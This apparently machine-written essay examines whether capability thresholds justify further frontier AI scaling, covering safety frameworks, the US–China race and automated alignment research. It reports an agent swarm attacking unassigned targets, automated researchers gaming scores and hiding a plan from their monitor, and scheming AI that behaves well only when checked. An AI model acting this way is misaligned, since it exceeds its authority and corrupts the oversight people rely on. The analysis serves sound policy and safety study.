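# Can a stated capability threshold justify continued scaling of frontier AI?

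## How a capability threshold is used to justify scaling

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that a developer or government uses to make a decision, such as whether to train a stronger system, release it or stop. The companies that build the most capable systems warn that their products could do great harm, but they often cite a capability level to justify building stronger ones. They argue that they must reach that level, that they must stay ahead of a rival, or that they may continue because their systems have not yet reached the level they consider dangerous.

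### Frontier models and scaling

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that a single model can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing, translating, programming and answering questions. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists another definition, under which a frontier model must also be capable enough to threaten public safety. It also reports critics' view that the term is hype that draws attention away from present harms and towards hypothetical ones. California's Senate Bill 53 sets a numerical threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in training, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) avoids a fixed figure because the boundary changes with the technology and with the tools and permissions a model has.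 If the frontier is defined by comparison with other models, it advances whenever any developer builds a more capable one, so a company that wants to stay there has to keep building too.

Scaling means making models more capable by using more computing power, data and research to train and run them. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the core of the process as training a predictor on a very large body of data, with most other techniques harnessing the intelligence this produces. A language model is trained by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text while an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors.

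The gains from scaling are regular enough for developers to plan around. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training with ten times more computing power tends to improve language understanding, image recognition and programming by a predictable amount, and this pattern has held across six orders of magnitude of model size. Researchers call such patterns scaling laws, but they are observed regularities and may break down beyond the range of present experience. They also predict technical measures rather than usefulness. For example, OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 although it had improved much as the scaling laws implied. A developer can forecast its next model's average error better than its particular abilities, so it may not know before a training run whether the model will cross a threshold it has stated.

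Scaling involves more than buying hardware. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, who thinks much of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using computing power more efficiently.

Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies build them. In the United States, they include OpenAI, Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Chinese developers are using open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, to close the gap.

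### Why continued scaling needs a defence

Frontier AI companies need a special argument for scaling because they consider their own product dangerous. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI undertook to operate as if the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning systems generally smarter than humans, were existential. It also held that society could not stop the development of such systems forever, and should not want to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), names loss of control over AI systems, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption among the dangers. His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads research on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their designers intend, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the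 AI race*. That is one researcher's personal judgement, and there are no past cases from which to calculate such a figure. But his employer is building the technology, and most of the people who would bear the risk are neither customers nor shareholders.

The expected benefits are part of the case for scaling. Amodei thinks that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so delay harms people too. Benefits on that scale are a reason to build the technology at some point, but they do not settle whether to build the next model now, before anyone knows how to control it. A capability threshold adds a reason why the next model cannot wait, or why it is still safe to build.

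Outsiders have reason to examine that justification closely, because developers profit from continued scaling. Axios estimated that roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, has pointed out that OpenAI has tried to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits while its leaders warn of danger.

Another option is pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei adds that outside evaluators should confirm that companies are taking the time they need. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. A developer that adopts pacing is still scaling, so it still has to justify continuing.

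### Target, lead and stopping thresholds

A target threshold is a capability level that a developer says it must reach before it can slow down or stop. Amodei gives an example when he explains why he now favours pacing. He argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone in a significant way, and researchers would have learned little about alignment from them. He thinks today's models are capable enough to be worth studying, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. On this account, the target was a model worth studying, and developers have reached it. But he names the target in hindsight and gives no measure of it, so readers cannot tell from his account how far away it was in 2023.

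A lead threshold is a margin over a rival, usually stated in months, that a developer or state says it must keep. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used such a threshold to argue against a pause in September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead on AI. He didn't give a number of months, and the margin he had in mind seems to be any lead at all.

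A stopping threshold is a capability level at which a developer says it will halt, or proceed only with stated safeguards. Developers usually set these thresholds out in a safety framework, a published policy that ties capability levels to the safeguards they require. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model at the High level, meaning one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm. If a model reaches the Critical level, meaning it could open new routes to severe harm, OpenAI must also have sufficient safeguards during development. Neither level commits the company to a permanent halt, since it may go past both once the safeguards are in place.

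A target threshold means scaling until the developer reaches it, a lead threshold means scaling as long as a rival is close behind, and a stopping threshold means scaling unless the developer reaches it. Only the target has a built-in end. A lead threshold can require scaling for as long as the rival keeps advancing. A stopping threshold permits scaling but gives no reason to want the next model, so a developer that uses one has to justify that model by its benefits, a target or a lead.

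Suppose a company's newest model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, the safeguards are not ready, and a rival is three months behind. Under its safety framework, the company should hold back, but its concern for keeping the lead is a reason to press on. If it has also said that it needs a still stronger model to help with safety research, that capability target is another reason to press on. A developer that appeals to all three considerations at different times can justify continuing in almost any situation, unless it has said beforehand which one takes priority.

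### Four conditions

Arguments from a target and from a lead have the same structure. Each claims that scaling now will prevent something worse later, and each succeeds only if four conditions hold:

1. Harm: the named level or lead must prevent a specified harm.
2. Need: further scaling must be necessary to get it.
3. Risk: the risk of getting there must be smaller than the harm prevented.
4. Conduct: the developer's behaviour must change once it has reached the level.

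A stopping threshold can justify scaling up to it only if four conditions hold. Stopping at the threshold must prevent a specified harm, scaling up to it must serve some need, and the risk below it must be acceptably small. The developer must also actually stop, or put the promised safeguards in place, when it reaches the threshold.

Testing the harm condition requires a claim specific enough to be wrong, which should include who would suffer what harm and how the capability or the lead would prevent it. Bessent names a rival but doesn't specify the harm. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, is somewhat more definite when he writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Testing his claim would require knowing what such a state could do with a lead of a given length, and what a democracy with the same lead would do to prevent it. For a target threshold, the best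 evidence would be a demonstration that models at the named level can do protective work that weaker models and human researchers cannot.

The need condition fails if something short of further scaling would achieve the same goal. Amodei praises today's models as material for research, which weakens the case for scaling for the sake of safety research, since developers already have those models. A state that wants to keep its lead might slow the follower instead of speeding up itself, which is one reason Amodei wants to keep American export controls. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States has other ways to restrain China, and believes that the American lead is larger than Amodei allows. If he is right, the United States has less need to speed up.

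The relevant evidence on risk includes tests of model behavior, incident records, reasoned estimates of the chance of catastrophe, and whatever outsiders can learn about how careful rival developers are. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Amodei holds that developers can build AI safely, but Mowshowitz objects that Amodei's essay doesn't explain why he believes this. The risk estimate should also include the developer's effect on its rivals, and Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the whole field.

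The conduct condition covers what the developer committed to before it reached the level, who could check, and what it did at earlier levels. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that safe AI was possible. Mowshowitz asks how Amodei would find out that he was wrong, and sees no answer in the essay. Embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors with lasting, employee-like access inside a company, could provide part of an answer. A developer that reaches its target and promptly names a further one has failed this condition, however good the new target is.

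### An invented comparison of risks

An example with invented numbers illustrates the risk condition. A careful developer and a less careful rival are both trying to build a very powerful system. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if the developer builds it first and 20% if the rival does. Let *q* be the chance that the rival builds the system if the developer stops, and assume that if the rival doesn't build it, nobody does.

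The risk of stopping is then *q* × 20%. If *q* is 80%, stopping carries a 16% risk and going on carries 10%, so going on is safer. If *q* is 40%, stopping carries an 8% risk and is safer. The two risks are equal when *q* is 50%, which is 10% divided by 20%.

So far the developer is certain to win if it continues, an assumption that favors continuing. Suppose instead that it wins only 70% of the time. The risk of continuing is then 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 20%, or 13%. If racing also leaves the developer less time for safety work, so that its own risk rises from 10% to 15%, the risk of continuing becomes 0.7 × 15% + 0.3 × 20%, or 16.5%.

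| If the developer goes on | Risk of going on | Going on is safer only if *q* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| It is certain to arrive first, at 10% risk | 10% | 50% |
| It arrives first in 70% of cases, at 10% risk | 13% | 65% |
| It arrives first in 70% of cases, at 15% risk | 16.5% | 82.5% |

The answer depends mainly on *q*, the chance that the rival reaches the capability even if the developer stops. If the rival is certain to reach it, being even slightly more careful than the rival favours continuing, but if *q* is below 50%, even a developer twice as careful as the rival should stop. Much of the disagreement over lead thresholds is about the value of *q*, and people who say that a rival "won't pause" are in effect setting it close to 100%.

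But *q* can change, depending on what the rival believes, whether it can obtain chips and copy methods, and whether the two sides can reach an agreement. Axios describes the laboratories as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by pressing on whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. If the two developers in the example slowed down together, and the extra time cut the risk to 5% whoever arrived first, the outcome would be better than every row of the table. A developer that compares going on only with stopping alone would miss this option. It is unclear whether such an agreement is possible. *Pacing the Frontier* says that the world still lacks the technical and governance tools for it.

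The example counts only catastrophes. Someone who also values curing diseases sooner would accept a somewhat higher risk. Someone who thinks a two-year delay would make even the rival's system safer would lower the 20% figure.

### The position in December 2026

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Amodei and the OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman separately called for limits on AI development, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed a proposed global pact to keep humans in control. Development continued, and in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published that day, Altman and Brockman called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Anthropic had delayed pre-training, the main stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It also adopted a 14-day wait before using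 a new model to help build its successors, although Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, dismissed Amodei's proposals as regulatory capture, meaning rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement, which left the laboratories largely free to choose their own thresholds and judge when they had reached them.

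## Scaling until AI can help make AI safe

One defence of scaling is that stronger AI will make AI less dangerous. On this view, a developer that stopped too early would have a hazardous technology and no good way to make it safe. Proponents have different goals. Some want models capable enough for researchers to learn from, while others want AI that can do safety research itself. Others want defenders, especially in cybersecurity, to have the strongest models before attackers do.

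### Models worth studying

The first of these arguments goes back at least to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), where the company gave the need for safety research on frontier models as a major reason for its own existence. It held that scientists seldom make rapid progress without close contact with the thing they study. Smaller models might in principle have been enough, but Anthropic thought they were not, for four reasons:

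- The most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is debate, in which AI systems argue a question before a judge.
- Researchers need to see how methods and properties change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence will probably have to come from large models.

Anthropic admitted that safety research could speed up the release of dangerous technology, but it feared that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers far behind the frontier. It trained the first Claude in spring 2022, kept it mainly for research, and began releasing Claude once the gap to the best public models had narrowed. The company also acknowledged that making advanced AI safe might be impossible, and that even then AI could appear safe until very powerful systems exist. In that case, researchers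 could find each model they study manageable and get no warning before the dangerous one.

When Amodei endorsed pacing in September 2026, he in effect declared that this target had been met. He said that slowing down in 2023 to work on alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, and called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Developers rarely declare a target met, and even more rarely change their advice as a result. Amodei did both, which counts in his favour on the conduct condition.

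Amodei's account also shows a difficulty with waiting for such models. He came to favour pacing because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. The swarm was dangerous because of the same abilities that make today's models informative, such as acting coherently over many steps and deceiving people. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. If he is right, models could become capable of catastrophic damage soon after they become worth studying, and pacing would have to create the time for the research that reaching the target was supposed to make possible.

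The two statements are also in some tension. In March 2023 Anthropic defended building frontier models on the grounds that safety research needed them, yet by Amodei's later account researchers could learn little about alignment from that year's models. The statements are consistent if the early models were worth building mainly as steps towards later ones. But in that case nobody could have checked the 2023 justification against the research of the time.

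### AI that does safety research

A more ambitious target is an AI system that does safety research. OpenAI adopted this goal in *Introducing Superalignment* in July 2023. The company gave a new team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, four years and 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to find a way of controlling AI much smarter than people. Its existing methods relied on people judging a model's behaviour, and people cannot reliably judge systems much smarter than they are. OpenAI therefore planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to align stronger systems step by step.

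The team lasted less than a year. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Fortune (2024) that it never received the promised computing power, and OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024 after both leaders had left. The failure is evidence about OpenAI's priorities but little evidence about whether the plan could work. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI stated a later and broader aim of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and claimed to have already reached a preliminary "research intern" goal. Such a researcher could work on alignment, or just as well on making models more capable.

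In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith works out the reasoning behind such plans. He had earlier given the name "AI for AI safety" to the wider project of using AI labour to improve humanity's ability to handle the alignment problem. He describes one feedback loop in which AI speeds up the building of stronger AI, and another in which it speeds up safety work. If only the first loop runs on AI labour, which is faster and more plentiful than human labour, the humans working on safety will probably not have enough time.

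Carlsmith's milestone is AI that safely does every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He calls this an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term he takes from Leike. He argues for building one first, rather than having humans do all the research for a safe superintelligence themselves. He reasons that an alignment MVP is no harder to build than a safe superintelligence, so if humans could build the superintelligence unaided, they could also build the MVP and then work faster. If they couldn't, the MVP might still be within their reach. He considers long global pauses and other alternatives, but thinks it unwise to count on any of them.

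The plan needs a period in which AI is good enough to help but can't yet escape human control. Carlsmith expects such a period because he thinks an AI able to take control from humans could also do alignment research at the level of top experts. He also thinks a rogue AI would probably have to solve the alignment problem for itself at some point. So somebody would probably have AI capable of the research for at least some time before any loss of control.

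This reasoning gives the order of events but not the length of the window. Researchers might get a great deal done in two years but would get very little done in two weeks, particularly if AI was meanwhile speeding up the development of its successors. Carlsmith lists shortage of time among the ways the plan could fail, and he considers restraint on capabilities extremely important even for developers who follow it. His argument therefore supports entering the window and slowing down there, but not scaling as fast as possible until AI can help with safety.

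### The August 2026 experiment

By 2026 researchers could test part of the claim. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built AI agents to investigate how to train a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. This problem resembles humans supervising AI smarter than themselves. The agents outperformed human researchers. Leike, who had moved to Anthropic, was a co-author.

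In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran a broader test in August. They chose ten alignment failures that already had benchmarks, including deception, sycophancy (giving way to a user's mistaken belief), jailbreaks (complying with a disguised harmful request) and reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). For each one, they had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for a training method that would reduce the failure in a small open model.

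The work began with a survey of the literature. Five agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a method, wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any result, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and submitted the model to a separate evaluator. The agents could read each other's results but could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or use benchmark data. A monitoring model read their code to enforce these rules. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

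They measured success as the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that improves from 60% to 90% has closed three quarters of its gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five benchmarks. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 40%, compared with 57% using an ordinary average.

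According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap across the ten failures. On all ten, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and, with few exceptions, to Petri, an automated audit that tests a model in adversarial conversations.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the failures.

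| | Automated researchers | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Failures covered | Ten | Seven |
| Time | Up to 48 hours | Up to eight hours |
| Could they test and revise? | Yes, over roughly 150 scored methods | No |
| Cost per hour | About $4 per agent, without training costs | $150 per person |
| Share of deception gap closed | 85% (average across runs) | 20% (average of six researchers) |

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. Thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

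Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest, because the humans had to submit a method without trying it. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy measurements, so luck probably inflated it. If 150 equally good methods differed only by chance, the top one would score about 2.6 standard deviations above its true level. The unseen benchmark and the Petri audits show that luck does not explain the whole improvement, but they do not fix the problems with the comparison to people. On deception, Anthropic puts the agents' advantage over the best human proposal at 20%, far less than the gap between 85% and 20% suggests. The volunteers may also have been weaker than the best researchers at frontier companies.

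A second trial came closer to the plan's requirement that a model improve a stronger successor. Claude Sonnet 5 had to correct all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best scored 65%, against 72% for the released model. It needed only about 2,400 training examples. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the final score, and production training must address many problems besides these ten.

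Chen and colleagues first published the work as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The revised title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which describes the result better. The agents improved behaviour that people had already identified and learned to measure. Nobody checked whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks. If a failure is still unknown, there is also no benchmark on which an agent can improve the score.

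The experiment supports the case for a target threshold by making the idea of an automated safety researcher much more credible than it was in 2023. But existing models did this work, so it gives no reason to build stronger ones for research of the same kind. The models they worked on were also small, with roughly two to seven billion parameters in the main trials, so some useful safety research does not need a frontier model as its subject. The defenders' best answer is that the hardest problems are of a different kind, and Chen and colleagues agree that some failures may appear only when an AI system works independently for days. The experiment does not show whether stronger models would solve those problems.

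### Whether the helper also speeds up the danger

Alignment research requires reading papers, writing code and running experiments, but so does building stronger AI. A developer that reaches its target may therefore automate both at once, and capability research may well be easier to automate. Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. Some work is judged by whether a number, such as a test score, goes up. Normal science depends on experiments and mathematics, where researchers have a good record of reaching agreement. They have a much weaker record in conceptual research, such as deciding whether an argument for a system's safety is sound, which depends mostly on thinking and debate. Alignment research includes more of this conceptual work than capability research, which has many numbers to raise.

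A reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* goes further, arguing that capability research may be easier to automate than alignment research, however hard people work on alignment. The commenter reasons that developers can ultimately measure capability by revenue or by the output of chips and electricity, but must rely on fallible human judgement to assess alignment. They can also recover from a failed capability project and try again. Chen and colleagues similarly worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get.

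Carlsmith replies that poor evaluation also holds back capability research. An AI that cheats on coding tasks wastes its developer's time, so companies have strong commercial reasons to fix the problem, and some of what they learn should carry over to safety. He also thinks that much alignment research is normal science, which developers could automate first and use to find better ways of checking the rest. But he accepts that these fixes may come too late, after AI has sped up capability research or become more likely to scheme against its developers.

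Defenders can also say that a developer decides what its automated researchers work on. It could assign most of them to safety and limit their use in building successors, and Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small step of that kind. This is a good reply if the developer keeps to the allocation while competitors press ahead. The nearest precedent, OpenAI's unmet promise of computing power, is discouraging. An enforceable rule about how much AI labour goes to safety would strengthen the case for this target much more than a further rise in capability would.

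### Trusting the helper before its work can be checked

The plan also looks circular. Developers want an AI to do safety research because they cannot yet make very capable AI trustworthy, but they must trust that AI before they can use its results. The AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) described OpenAI's first step as working out how to build a "trustworthy" alignment researcher, so the plan began with a version of the problem it was meant to solve. An AI secretly pursuing its own aims could sabotage the research or hold back its best work.

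Honest mistakes could be enough to make the plan fail. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a May 2026 UK AI Security Institute paper by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, argues that alignment research contains many "fuzzy" tasks that are hard to supervise. Automated researchers may make systematic errors on these tasks that neither people nor other AI systems notice. The developer could then receive a persuasive assessment that its next model is safe, and release a misaligned one. The paper contrasts this with a project that finds no solution, where the developer at least knows that it has failed.

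Carlsmith answers that the helper only has to match top human experts, and people have a better chance of checking work at that level than the work of a superintelligence. They can break a problem into smaller parts or have AI systems debate it. They can also examine the process behind the work, much as someone who doesn't understand string theory might judge a textbook by its authors' reputations and peer review. For example, researchers can train an AI on easy problems, test it on slightly harder ones they can still check, and use the results to estimate how reliable it will be on problems they can't check. A scheming AI could corrupt that evidence by behaving well only when people can check its work, so developers would have to detect or prevent scheming first. People can also keep control while using the helper by supervising it and intervening when they find a problem.

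The August experiment shows how well checking can work in favourable conditions. Monitors looked through 1,601 attempts and confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try for a better score by luck. In others, it imitated the benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and none became a reported result. But the 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitors caught, and Claude Opus 4.8 both powered the agents and confirmed each case. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's attempts to cheat still tend to appear in its written reasoning. It warns that this may not hold for future models.

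So the reply works well where an independent test can determine whether a method succeeded. It works less well for deciding whether a new, stronger system is safe to build or release, which is the judgement a developer most needs. Carlsmith points out that a flawed capability experiment wastes time, but a developer may not get the chance to correct a flawed safety assessment.

### Strong models for defenders first

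The third argument does not depend on a breakthrough in alignment research. A model that can find weaknesses in software helps both attackers exploit them and defenders fix them. If defenders get the model some months earlier, they can fix the weaknesses before attackers have a comparable tool. Amodei writes more generally that AI systems are likely to be "among our best tools" against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI, in its essay of 30 November 2026, listed cyber defence with science, medicine and business among the gains that make smarter AI imperative.

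The argument is strongest when attackers will soon have such models whatever the developer does. If the developer then refused to build one, hospitals, banks and governments would discover their weaknesses by being attacked. The argument also depends on the developer keeping the model from attackers and giving defenders early access, and on defenders fixing enough of the flaws it finds before attackers have similar models.

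But a developer can give defenders first access to its existing model without starting to train the next one. To justify the next model, it must show that defenders need abilities the present one lacks and that attackers are about to acquire those abilities. It must also account for the danger from its own system. In the incident that alarmed Amodei, the attacking agents belonged to a leading American developer, so a model intended for defence can cause harm before any criminal gets hold of it. A developer could reply that testing and containment can reduce this risk, while it has much less influence over an attacker's model.

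This target also moves, because defenders need to be ahead of attackers. Each improvement by attackers creates a case for another by defenders. In practice the target behaves like a lead threshold, and reaching it once gives no reason to stop scaling.

### How capable is capable enough?

Most statements of these targets leave the required level vague. In 2023 Anthropic spoke of "near-human-level" systems and OpenAI of a "roughly human-level" researcher, but both phrases leave open which tasks count and who would judge. Carlsmith's standard of top human experts is more demanding, but he notes that human researchers disagree about which alignment research is good, so it is unclear whose judgement would decide that an AI had matched the experts. Amodei wants more time before models reach "critical levels of capability" but doesn't define those levels in that passage.

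Defenders can fairly answer that nobody knows in advance what a research programme will need. Anthropic said in 2023 that it regarded its plans as short-term bets, which is sensible for research. This attitude is less satisfactory when the target is also used to justify imposing risk on other people, because a developer that can revise its target at any time can always say that the next model will be the useful one.

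A developer could be more specific without predicting every result. Like the August experiment, its target could include named failures, a hidden test, limits on side effects and a human comparison. For instance, it might say it needs automated researchers that can find alignment failures nobody has described to them and outperform experts who have time to test and revise their own ideas. The developer would also have to say why its present models fall short, who will run the test, and how much the developer will slow capability work once a model passes.

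## Staying ahead of a rival

Cyber defenders need the strongest models mainly because attackers may soon have them too. Supporters of a lead threshold apply the same reasoning to countries. They say the United States and its allies must keep building more capable AI because China is doing the same and the side with the better systems could dominate the other.

### The case for a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than the smartest people, to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers and produce a century's worth of military progress in less than a decade. He compares the resulting advantage to that of the US-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, whose military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but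 the coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war, destroying more than 3,000 tanks and losing 31. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and might even let the leader destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before the opponent could use them.

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead also matters for safety. If two countries are nearly level, each will rush through the most dangerous stage for fear of the other. With "a healthy lead, say 2 years", the democracies could give up part of it for safety, for example by delaying for six months while AI was rapidly improving itself, or by moving much of their computing power to alignment research. A two-month lead would leave them no margin. He regards an early safety treaty as fanciful, because either side could break it by racing ahead. He would offer China a deal only once it was clear that the United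 States would win.

Amodei proposed a related strategy in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would gain at least a temporary advantage in powerful AI by scaling quickly, securing its supply chain and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to achieve military superiority, and would share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. In time, its remaining opponents would find it better to accept the offer than to keep competing.

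In May 2026 his company turned this thinking into policy proposals. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two possible futures. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028 and the lead is growing. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, the Chinese state puts them to use faster, and cheap Chinese systems spread through much of the world. Anthropic thinks Chinese laboratories have the talent, energy and data to compete but not enough advanced chips. It says they have stayed close by smuggling chips, renting them in foreign data centres, and "distilling" American models, which means training their own models to imitate the outputs of American ones. It wants the US government to close these routes and promote American AI abroad.

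Anthropic gives three main reasons for wanting the lead. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and powerful AI could remove that limit. A state that controls a model with a new ability in targeting or hacking could deploy it within weeks. A close race would push companies to release models without proper tests and make governments reluctant to regulate them for fear of falling behind.

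Anthropic illustrates the military danger with its own Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese state could have used it to get deeper into critical American infrastructure. Anthropic is more specific about the harm than Bessent was, because it names the capability, the victim and the means.

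David Sacks, who coordinated the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, said the United States had to win the AI race to remain the leading economic and military power, according to *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), a Common Dreams opinion piece hostile to the policy. When a reporter asked Trump in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, he answered that the country was ahead of China and should stay there. He added that "whoever wins AI wins", a remark Kumari (2026) also reports in *AI slow down*.

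### Whether a lost lead is lost for good

The argument becomes more urgent if a country that falls behind can never catch up. Aschenbrenner writes that being months behind on AI of human-level generality "could mean being permanently left behind". The leader would use its AI to speed up research and build better AI, so its lead would grow. Anthropic makes a milder version of this argument about chips. More chips allow more experiments, experiments lead to better algorithms, and better models help build their successors.

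The gap can become permanent only if the leader improves faster than the follower and the follower cannot copy the leader's discoveries. Aschenbrenner doubts that American companies can prevent copying. In 2024 he wrote that their security was so weak that China could trivially infiltrate them, and he expected it to steal either the key algorithms or a finished model's weights, the numbers that make it work. A country that stole a model and took less care might then overtake the country that built it. So a developer that scales without much better security may also be improving its rival's AI, and a month spent on security could protect its lead more than a month spent on capability.

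### Three uses of a lead

People who agree that the United States should lead may want the lead for different purposes. For some, leading is an end in itself. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after attending Trump's inauguration in 2025. The advertisement told the president that "America Must Win the AI War". If winning is the goal, a bigger lead is always better, so even a large one gives no reason to slow down. Trump cited the American lead as a reason to carry on.

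Others want the lead for military advantage. A state with this aim has to keep its lead until it can deter or defeat its rival, or until the rival accepts its terms. It could in principle specify how much superiority it would need, but the amount would depend on weapons and defences as well as AI models.

A lead can also provide time for safety work. Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa* reports a February 2025 interview in which Amodei proposed using export controls to keep a two-year lead over China and devoting part of that time to safeguards. He feared that if the two countries were level, nothing would stop either from pushing on. On this view, the American lead is a reason to slow down, which is the opposite of Trump's conclusion.

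In his September 2026 essay, Amodei wants to use the months by which America is ahead to make AI safer. He writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead authoritarian regimes, and that Chinese projects will overtake them if they slow by more. He wants the lead to be as large as possible so that democracies have room to slow down. He also wants to avoid falling behind because he fears that a China in the lead could dominate democracies with weapons such as AI-driven drones.

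The military and safety uses compete for the same months. If the rival keeps its speed, the time available for safety is:

time for safety = present lead − smallest acceptable lead

A country that is 24 months ahead of its rival and thinks it needs an 18-month lead for military reasons can spend six months on safety. If it needs the same lead but is only seven months ahead, it can spend none. If it is seven months ahead and willing to end up level with its rival, it can spend all seven. In his sentence about pacing, Amodei sets the limit at the whole lead, as if a country needed no lead at all, but his fear of Chinese drones is a reason to keep part of it.

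The size of the US lead matters because Amodei hopes for an extra year or two of alignment work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates the lead at only about six to seven months, although it also argues that Chinese progress would slow if American progress did. Without that effect, using up the entire lead would allow little more than half a year of extra work. This is a good reason for him to seek an agreement with China as well, as he does.

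### How far ahead is far enough?

On a trip to Washington, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, heard from several people that the United States should get further ahead so that it could be more comfortable with pacing. When she asked how far would be enough, none had a clear answer. She concluded from the policies they favoured that their implicit answer was "the larger, the better". Chhabra (2025) expressed the same open-ended aim in Senate testimony for Anthropic, faulting the Biden administration for acting too slowly to "maintain and extend" the American lead.

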